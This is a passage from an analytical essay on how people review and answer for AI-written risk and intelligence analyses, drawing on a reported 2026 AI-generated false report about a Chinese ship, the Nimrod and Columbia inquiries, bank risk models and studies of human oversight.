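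The table doesn't show that a plant should drop its reviewers, because it weights all mistakes equally. An unnecessary second power supply costs some money, but leaving out a necessary one could kill people. If a missed hazard is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, a reviewer who raises ten false alarms for every real problem is worth having. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers change the draft on their own judgement. Physicians in these trials had to settle on an answer, but a safety reviewer can send someone to look at the wiring. A mistaken query then takes an hour of a technician's time and leaves the right figure in place. Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI can still make the analysis safer, as long as someone tests their doubts.

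It is harder to keep reviewers looking for mistakes when a draft contains few. A reviewer checking a draft that is 80% accurate finds a mistake about every five judgements, which is a good reason to keep checking. If the draft is 99% accurate, they may read a hundred judgements before finding one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it properly. Paying people for the errors they find works badly if there are hardly any to find, and stricter accountability for the errors they miss may not help if nobody discovers them for years.

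Managers will also have trouble telling which reviewers are checking carefully. If 99% of the AI's judgements are correct, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors makes six corrections in 1,000 judgements, while a colleague who signs without reading makes none. The careful reviewer's approved drafts are 99.6% accurate and the colleague's are 99% accurate. Unless somebody plants errors or investigates an accident, the colleague will look more efficient.

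## AI-written reports in intelligence analysis

Signing a safety document without reading it may cause no visible harm for years, but a mistake in intelligence work can matter much sooner. In spring 2026, US military aircraft took off because of a false report about a Chinese ship, written with the help of AI, before anyone had looked closely at the evidence behind it. The officers who acted on the report had ordinary reasons for trusting it.

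### How a report earns trust

Officers who receive an intelligence report can rarely examine the evidence themselves. It may be an intercepted call in a language they don't speak, or a document they aren't cleared to see. They rely instead on rules about how analysts work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the main rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), officially Intelligence Community Directive 203.

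The directive was a response to an intelligence failure. In October 2002 an official estimate stated that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but searchers found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion. In 2004 Congress told the agencies to evaluate their reports, including how well the reports expressed uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

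Analysts must identify the sources behind a judgement and describe whatever affects their quality, such as age, possible bias or an attempt to deceive. They must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the basis for it. The directive ties each likelihood phrase to a range, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. An analyst might write that a ship is likely to be carrying centrifuge parts and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement depends entirely on one intercepted message. The directive forbids putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

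A report must also separate intelligence from assumptions, state any assumption that a conclusion depends on, and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. It should assess plausible alternative explanations and list signs that would change the judgement. These requirements are close to the four tests of understanding from the leak detector example, but the directive applies them to the document instead of a person. That made little difference when only people could write such documents, because a report that discussed the alternatives was decent evidence that somebody had thought about them. The 2015 directive and its 2022 amendment do not mention AI.

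Each agency has to evaluate its finished reports against the standards and use the results in training, which can improve later reports. But the directive doesn't require a second person to check a report against the evidence before it goes out, although an agency may have its own rule about that. The directive also tells analysts to deliver reports in time for someone to act on them, which in a war may mean very quickly.

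### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which is mostly intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included the components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. It is unclear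 whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept and board the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

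The whole account depends on anonymous sources, and some parts depend on fewer than others. Readers can count the sources in the passages of CNN's article that appear in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two |
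| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The Defense Department has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately reply to the newspaper. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all got it from CNN, so their reports add little assurance. The story's four sources make its outline fairly credible. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one person's opinion, and boarding the ship might have led only to a furious diplomatic protest.

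### Who could have caught the mistake

Nobody has explained publicly why the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made something up. The chatbot might equally have misread a product code, or connected a company named in an intercept with a harmless item on the manifest.

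The analyst was in the best position to find out, having the question, the answer and presumably access to the intelligence on the manifest. The analyst could have opened any documents the chatbot cited, but if it gave only a conclusion, the analyst knew little more about its basis than anyone who read the report later. Either way, the mistake was a false statement about cargo, which is easier to catch than an omission.

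The second use of AI, formatting a finding as a standard report, can add claims to the finding. A standard report is supposed to cover sources, confidence and alternatives, and a language model can write suitable sentences for all three. ODNI treats confidence as an analyst's own, based on the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. If a model writes "moderate confidence", it may be that no person has that confidence. The ship report is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it stated a confidence level or who chose it.

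The officers who received the report were much worse off. Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Until recently, writing a report in that format took an analyst hours and was hard to do without reading the material. An officer could reasonably infer that a person had looked at the manifest, considered ordinary explanations and chosen the wording with care. AI can now produce the same format in seconds, with or without any of that work, so the inference no longer holds. The format also didn't show that AI was involved, which officials learned only when they examined the report more closely.

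Hardwig's defence of relying on experts doesn't cover this case very well, because the commander trusted the analyst, the analyst trusted the chatbot, and nobody beyond the chatbot had reasons to give. A phone call might have exposed this, because a commander can ask "Which item on the manifest, and what else could it be?" without any training in nuclear engineering.

It would also have helped to ask how often such an alarm turns out to be true. Suppose analysts run a chatbot over 10,000 cargo manifests, and one of the ships really is carrying nuclear weapons components. The chatbot flags that ship, and it wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others, which is about 10 ships. The chance that a flagged ship is carrying the components is then

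1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

On the directive's scale, 9% is "very unlikely", although the chatbot was right about 99.9% of the manifests. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever people search many cases for something very rare. A commander might still decide to board at 9%, given the stakes, but that would be a different decision from boarding a ship that a report describes as carrying the components.

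### Did the checking work?

The story also has a more favourable reading. Officials went back to the evidence, found the error and stopped the operation before anything happened at sea. On the checking view, that is how the system should work, and the commander didn't need to understand cargo manifests. People also make such mistakes without AI. Human analysts wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and no one corrected it in time.

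I would be more reassured if it were clear why the officials looked again.

A routine check before every boarding would probably catch the next error too, but one officer's hunch might not. The timing doesn't suggest a routine check, since aircraft had already taken off. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks work, because false reports that nobody examines don't get reported in the news as close calls.

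The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a failed check on targeting, in which the military missed a note saying that one of the targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. AI didn't cause that shortage, which began before language models wrote any reports, but the military is now speeding up the production of reports when it may already have too few people who can check them.

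### AI as a co-author of reasoning

In the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues more broadly that generative AI takes part in analysts' reasoning. Older technologies, such as new sensors, gave analysts more material, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI suggests hypotheses, summarises the evidence and influences how analysts frame a problem before they have decided how to approach it, and it does so again each time they return to it. Pfaff therefore calls it a co-author.

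The ship case shows how this could happen. Once a chatbot has answered "nuclear weapons components", an analyst is likely to ask next which components they are, not whether they are weapons components at all. The analyst may then work carefully from a false premise.

Pfaff also expects junior analysts to have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to judge evidence, and expects AI to push analysts towards mainstream interpretations. The essay is an argument and has no new data. Its claim that AI cannot think relies partly on a language model's answer when asked whether it can reason, which is poor evidence. But the main argument does not need that claim, because a tool can steer an analyst's reasoning whether or not the tool thinks.

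The essay appeared three months before CNN's story, so the ship is a reasonable test of its five recommendations.

Pfaff would require analysts to mark what AI contributed to a report and to describe the prompts they used. This requirement would have had the best chance of stopping the error early. Readers would have known from the start what AI had contributed, which officials discovered last, and the prompt would have led them to the manifest. But a label doesn't show whether a claim is true, and readers will probably stop noticing labels once most reports carry them.

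Another recommendation is to insist on dissent, devil's advocacy and the analysis of alternatives. This could well have worked, because a colleague assigned to argue that the cargo was innocent would have had to find out what it was. But Directive 203 already calls for the analysis of alternatives, and an analyst in a hurry can have AI write that too.

Pfaff also recommends using several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all converge on one answer. If the chatbot invented the cargo, a second model would probably not have invented the same one. But if the intelligence was misleading, a second model might have made the same mistake, and commanders would then have had a false report that seemed to be confirmed.

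Training in the weaknesses of AI might have persuaded this analyst to open the manifest, but a similar lesson only partly protected the students in Skitka's experiment from following wrong instructions.

The last recommendation is for audit logs, validation steps and reviews after mistakes. Logs and reviews come too late to prevent the first error of its kind. But if comparable errors really had happened before, a proper review of one might have produced a new rule in time for this one. The operation was stopped because somebody read the underlying intelligence. The validation steps, which Pfaff mentions without describing, come closest to that.

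### Whether structured techniques improve judgement

Pfaff's hopes for better tradecraft rest partly on structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for thinking through a problem. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence *against* it ranks highest.

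For the ship, the explanations might be weapons components, ordinary industrial equipment or a mistake in the manifest. Suppose an intercept shows that the buyer wanted the delivery kept quiet. The technique is meant to make analysts notice that this does little to separate the first two explanations, because a smuggler of ordinary goods under sanctions would want secrecy too.

It is unclear whether the analysis of competing hypotheses makes analysts more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the technique with 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned it. All the analysts judged the probability of several hypotheses in an invented case where the correct probabilities could be calculated. Those who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less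 accurate than those of analysts who worked however they liked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that trained analysts did not follow all of the technique's steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes.

These were small tests of one technique on an artificial problem with the numbers supplied. Real analysts often have to work out the hypotheses themselves, and the technique may help more with that. Still, agencies have taught such methods for decades with very little evidence that they work.

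A statistical method did far better in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the results across several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. An agency that only wanted accurate probabilities should probably do this. But if a minister asks why the figure is 35%, each analyst can explain only their own estimate, not the average. The method that most improved accuracy therefore does nothing for the minister's understanding, while a table of hypotheses and evidence at least gives the minister something to question.

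Published trials of working intelligence analysts using language models are scarce, and the closest good evidence comes from forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Some could consult a language model instructed to forecast well, and others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no predictions, although one unusual question affected the results a good deal.

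Oddly, the deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. It may still have supplied useful facts, or talking through the question may have made people think harder. Either explanation gives the information view some support. But the participants chose when to consult the model and made the final forecast themselves, and the study measured their accuracy but didn't test whether they could explain their forecasts. It also doesn't show how receiving a forecast in a finished report affects a reader.

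### The CIA's AI co-workers

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that all the agency's analytic platforms will have the coworkers within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year and that Ellis said people would still make the important decisions.

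Ellis also announced that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. Defense One writes only that AI generated the report, while Semafor describes it as written without human involvement and The Decoder as fully autonomous. The difference matters because an analyst who checked the report against its sources before release could answer questions about it. The agency has not published the report or said what it was about.

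CIA director John Ratcliffe defended the pace that summer, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). His point is fair, since slow or missing intelligence has its own dangers, but it would be easier to accept if the agency had shown how it will find out when a report is wrong.

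The promise that AI won't do the thinking is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements. These are the conclusions at the front of a report, and often the only part a busy official reads. Writing one requires deciding what to conclude from the evidence, how likely that conclusion is and which doubts to mention. An analyst who starts from an AI draft can change all of that, but will be reacting to choices the software has already made. If policymakers delegate their sense-making to analysts, as Martin put it, analysts who use AI drafts may delegate part of it to the software without the policymakers knowing.

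Software that only checks drafts against tradecraft standards could catch a missing confidence level or an unstated assumption, but it can't verify that the cargo is what the draft claims. The ship report already looked like a proper intelligence report, and making it conform more closely to Directive 203 would have made it more convincing.

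## How AI differs from the staff and contractors who wrote such analyses before

Reports that looked right misled officials long before AI could write them. Willard and Hardwig argued that nobody in charge of anything complicated can avoid relying on other people's expertise. This accurately describes how decision makers work, and a sceptic could add that a minister who never understood the staff paper loses nothing when software writes it instead. But such reliance has sometimes ended in disaster, and the inquiries that followed are unusually good evidence of what it needs in order to work.

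### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not get to. The first of the design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969.

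BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. BAE did the first two phases and a ministry team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the 2009 *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

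BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE still gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the sign-off took place at a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ signed without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team had not read them carefully.

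The ministry's own team handled the outstanding hazards in the third phase and rated H73 "Tolerable", so Haddon-Cave's description of the safety case in the 2017 speech as entirely outsourced is a little too simple. Moving the work back inside the ministry did not help, because the team had never examined what BAE gave it. The inquiry said the team had "outsourced its thinking". Almost everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

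The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the analysis, and few of them knew it existed. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about safety cases written by outside consultants. Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety". Consultants padded reports to justify their invoices, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and tended to conclude what the customer wanted. Auditors then checked that everyone had followed the process. The inquiry recommended short "risk cases", written in-house with the operators' help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

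Nimrod supports the sceptic on one point, that people can fail to understand a human-written analysis as completely as an AI-written one. It supports the authorship view less than it first appears to, because someone who hadn't written the safety case could still have asked how many hazards were open, and asking that alone would have stopped the sign-off. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) advised organisations that must outsource to remain an "intelligent customer", one that still asks a contractor to explain and prove things. But he also warned in the speech that outsourcing erodes the in-house skills and memory that an intelligent customer needs.

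### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers analysed the strike while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers accepted their conclusion. On 1 February the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the engineers' analysis almost hour by hour.

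Engineers at Boeing, a contractor, used a formula called Crater. It gives the depth, p, to which debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had tested the formula only with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Its speed, density and proportions were within the formula's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches, above the limit of 2. The formula still gives an answer for a diameter of 6 inches, without any sign that the answer is a guess.

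Crater's answer was alarming because it predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a tougher layer at the base of each tile. Both reasons had some merit, but nobody knew whether the formula would also overestimate the damage from something 400 times larger. For the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, the engineers used a similar formula tested with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice, but the foam had in fact broken the front edge.

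The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it for this analysis. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. The shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase risk, yet nobody consulted the California team.

The engineers knew how uncertain they were and wanted photographs of the wing. Managers did not pursue the requests for photographs, and the engineers dropped a slide about the requests from their briefing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprints another of the engineers' slides, whose title suggests that the test data were "conservative", meaning that they tended to overpredict damage. The fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appears only in the slide's bottom lines.

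The briefing took 40 minutes. The managers in charge of the mission then heard a version lasting about three minutes, without the slides. The speaker mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but agreed when the chair, Linda Ham, asked whether the lack of a burn-through meant there was no catastrophic damage, only a tile to replace. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes omitted the foam. The managers believed the strike would only require repairs after landing, as several of them had believed before the analysis began. A flight director had already told the crew there was no concern.

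Columbia is harder for the sceptic to use than Nimrod. Here the authors were honest, worried and close at hand, and so many engineers came to the briefing that some had to stand in the hallway. People usually cite such advantages when they say that human staff are safer to rely on than AI. The advantages made no difference here, because the managers did not ask and most of the doubt had dropped out of the summary by the time it reached them.

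Both cases come from inquiries into disasters, which are bound to find that somebody failed to read or ask something. Managers may have signed many other analyses just as carelessly without anything going wrong. The two cases therefore show how relying on such analyses can fail, but they are no basis for estimating how often it does.

### Risk models at banks before 2008

Before the financial crisis, the boards of many banks relied on models of products that they did not understand. A common measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. If it is $50 million, the bank could still lose $60 million or $6 billion on the remaining day. A director could quote the $50 million correctly to shareholders without knowing that it does not measure how large that day's loss could be.

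A supposedly safe strategy at the Swiss bank UBS led to write-downs of $18.7 billion, according to OECD (2008). UBS later conceded that its risk control had relied too much on statistical models and that it had rarely questioned outside agencies' credit ratings, Swissinfo reported. The bank also judged its investment arm's dependence on value at risk "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Better understanding alone might not have prevented the losses, since UBS also blamed incentives that rewarded revenue without regard to risk.

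### Questions, reasons and doubts

A manager can question an AI system at any hour, repeat a basic question and avoid going through layers of staff. During the Columbia mission, someone could have asked what size of debris the tests had covered and had the answer in seconds. Software can also attach a source to every factual claim much faster than a human author could, as Mandelli and colleagues' reactor-report system did. But people have to ask, and those in Ma and colleagues' negotiation study hardly ever asked the chatbot to check or justify anything. Columbia's managers might not have made any better use of a chatbot than they did of their engineers.

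Whether the answers are true depends on the kind of question. BAE's staff knew how many hazards were open and concealed it. An AI system has no contract to protect, and anyone can check its count against the hazard log. But its explanation of why it set a hazard aside may be something it has just composed, as the Cipher Brief practitioners warned. The engineers who discounted Crater's result could explain their reasons, and the explanation showed exactly where they had gone beyond the tests. People rationalise too, but an engineer can at least remember what they considered at the time.

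Columbia's engineers also raised their doubts without being asked. AI systems can do this if someone designs them to, as Mandelli and colleagues did with their markers for missing evidence. But GPT-5.2 gave no warning when it left out the reactor protection system. A long list of doubts can also swamp the reader, as Bloomfield points out. Almost anything might undermine a safety argument, so the reader still has to judge which few doubts matter in a particular project. BAE had labelled H73 as open, but the label did no good among so many others. An engineer who refuses to leave a manager's doorway shows how urgent a doubt is, which is hard to tell from item 23 on a list. But Bloomfield found that discussing a safety argument with the models helped with understanding it, although it was also "somewhat addictive" and could displace thinking. That is one expert's experience, and an expert is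 well placed to ignore bad suggestions.

AI can also drop a qualification, as the Columbia briefing did. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro turn 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 13% of cases. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". Converting prose into logic is harder than summarising it, newer models would probably do better, and the study had no human comparison. Still, a manager who reads an AI summary of an AI draft would have little reason to suspect that such a phrase was missing.

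Human authors may also care about the result in a way that software does not. Sir Clive Loader, the commander of the RAF's air operations, pointed out that air and ground crews have the greatest personal interest in an aircraft's safety. That is a strong reason to want them as authors, but it does not apply to a back-office consultant who has never seen the aircraft and mainly wants to finish the contract. AI may be able to replace that consultant with very little loss, but a great deal could be lost if it replaces the engineer who works beside the equipment. AI is not neutral either, because the company that wants approval usually writes its instructions. Mitchell and colleagues' worry about models trained on users' approval is a version of Haddon-Cave's complaint about consultants who told the customer what it wanted to hear.

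### One author for many organisations

Before 2008, banks around the world relied on ratings from the same few agencies, so a mistake in one rating could affect all of them. AI could have the same effect on risk analysis. Suppose ten similar plants share a hazard, and each has its own analyst with a 10% chance of missing it. Now suppose all ten switch to one AI model that is less likely to miss the hazard. Because the model gives every plant the same answer, a miss would leave the hazard undetected at all ten.

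| | Ten separate analysts | One AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given plant's analysis misses the hazard | 10% | 5% |
| Average number of plants that miss it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all ten miss it | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

Each plant is better off with the AI model and so has good reason to choose it. But with separate analysts, some plant will almost certainly find the hazard and can warn the others, whereas if every plant uses the model, there is a 5% chance that none of them finds it. The leak detectors that shared a power supply had the same problem on a smaller scale. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because human analysts share textbooks, standards and sometimes consultants, and one model can give different answers to different prompts. A shared model also has an advantage, because once someone discovers the blind spot, a single correction can fix it everywhere.

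Using several models helps only if they have different blind spots. The two that Bloomfield asked for doubts about a safety argument identified similar core risks. Bloomfield then tried a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, catch some more and see how many have tags. If two models list n₁ and n₂ doubts and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

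This came to about 70 for the full lists and about 30 for the most important doubts. Bloomfield regards the figures as speculative because shared problems in the training data mean the two lists are not independent.

Blind spots shared by both models would make the formula underestimate the number of hazards, so the analysis would look more complete than it is. Suppose a plant has 40 hazards, and neither model can recognise 15 of them. Each model lists 20 of the other 25, and 16 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. Together the models have found 24 hazards, so only one seems to be missing, when 16 are. A maintenance worker who knows of a single hazard on neither list would be more informative than a third model with similar training.

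### More pages per reviewer

Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, while a team would have managed about 7 to 10. A reviewer who can carefully check 30 pages a day could easily keep up with the team, but would need seven days to check one day of Gordian's output. The consultants whom Haddon-Cave criticised added bulk at their customers' expense. Extra pages now cost almost nothing to produce, but they make extra work for whoever has to read them.

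AI can also solve a problem that Haddon-Cave found across the military. Safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed, left out decades of wear, and then sat on shelves. AI can redo an analysis whenever something changes. If the ministry postpones an aircraft's retirement by five years, or a crew reports another fuel leak, the software can rework every affected section within hours. A manager can also ask what happens if the leak rate doubles, which a contractor might have billed as a new job. For people who use these features, AI may well be better than the contractors it replaces.

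Reviewers have to check each new version. Bloomfield describes a tool that might reduce this work by building a safety argument from general theories that people have written down, such as how to split a requirement into parts. The software does the rest the same way each time, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. The work is at an early stage, and the theories can be hard to understand, but it suggests that reviewers might keep up with fast drafting by checking the theories used to generate the pages instead of every page.

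### Who learns to do the analysis

When the ministry contracted out the Nimrod work, its own staff lost the chance to learn from it, but BAE's staff could still learn, and the ministry could in principle have hired people with the skill back. If AI drafts the analysis, there may be no junior engineers at either organization learning by doing the work. This is probably the most important difference between AI and earlier outsourcing and, if Bainbridge was right, the one whose effects will take longest to appear.

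The Columbia accident suggests how this could matter. The Houston engineer had formal training in Crater but little experience with it, and was already uneasy about using it this way. Telling a room full of managers that the formula was irrelevant would have taken confidence. The Board thinks experienced people in California might have advised against using Crater. If nobody there had learned to use it either, there would have been no one to consult.

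Recent evidence supports this but comes from other kinds of work. In the programming experiments, people learned less when AI could write the code for them. There are still no data to support Pfaff's prediction about junior intelligence analysts. The experiments were also short, and someone who spends ten years reviewing AI drafts might catch up. Moreover, drafting was not always good training. Haddon-Cave found that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some safety cases by filling in a standard format, and a junior engineer who did the same would have learned very little about aircraft.

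### After an accident

The Nimrod inquiry held three people at BAE, three on the ministry's team and two at QinetiQ primarily responsible for their organisations' failings. BAE, whose staff had written the analysis, also had to answer in public, and it accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). An AI model cannot take responsibility in this way, so the responsibility has to rest with the people and companies that used or supplied it.

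Investigators can test a model in ways they can't test a person. If the company has kept the prompts, the source documents and the exact version of the model, they can rerun the analysis a hundred times and count how often it misses the hot pipe. They can also remove one drawing and see whether the answer changes. A human author who has had years to regret a decision can't make it again with a fresh mind. These tests are possible only if the records and the model survive until the investigation. That may be difficult, because AI developers replace their models every few months, and the hot pipe had been in the Nimrod's design for about 37 years when XV230 caught fire.

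## Who answers for a decision based on AI-written analysis

Nobody can discipline an AI model after an accident, so people or companies have to answer for what it wrote. Suppose the plant with the two leak detectors accepts an AI-written analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. Then the shared power supply fails, both detectors go dead, and a leak injures two workers. Investigators would want to know who is to blame, who can explain the analysis and who had the power to decide otherwise, and these could easily be different people.

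| | Signed the analysis | Can explain the 1 in 10,000 | Could have prevented the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing engineer | Yes | In part | Only by holding up a document that was due |
| Plant manager | Yes | No | Yes, by asking for a test of the detectors |
| Executive who bought the AI tool and set the review time | No | No | Yes, by paying for a longer review |
| Supplier of the tool | No | No, but can rerun the model | Perhaps, by testing the tool on shared causes |

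The two people who signed the document will probably be blamed. The executive, whose name isn't on it, decided how many hours the engineer had, and that may have mattered more than how the engineer used them.

### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

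Elish's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that too much water was flowing in. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

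Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But blaming only the operators hides the responsibility of the engineers who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored clogged filters for weeks, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance.

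A reviewer with an AI-written draft is in a somewhat similar position, because the draft may leave out a crucial fact about the plant. But the operators had minutes to react, while a reviewer can visit the plant, ask for more time or refuse to sign. Elish's idea therefore fits best where managers allow too little time for anyone to review the draft properly, so that the reviewer's signature does little for safety and mostly gives the organisation someone to blame.

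Inquiries can avoid blaming only the person most directly involved if they investigate widely enough. The Nimrod inquiry named people at three organisations, including senior figures, and not just the last person to sign. Elish's evidence comes largely from news coverage and first reactions, in which people are quicker to blame whoever was most directly involved.

People also probably can't pass much of the blame on to an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had behaved selfishly after receiving selfish advice. The observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one (37.8 against 35.7 on the researchers' scale), and they punished people no less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. The study tested selfishness rather than honest mistakes about a power supply, but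 a manager who blames an AI should probably expect no more sympathy than one who blames a consultant.

### Rules that put a human in charge

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 emphasise that officials remain free to override the machine. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

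Green's experiments with Chen found that people couldn't tell when a risk score was wrong, and he argues that most people can't provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

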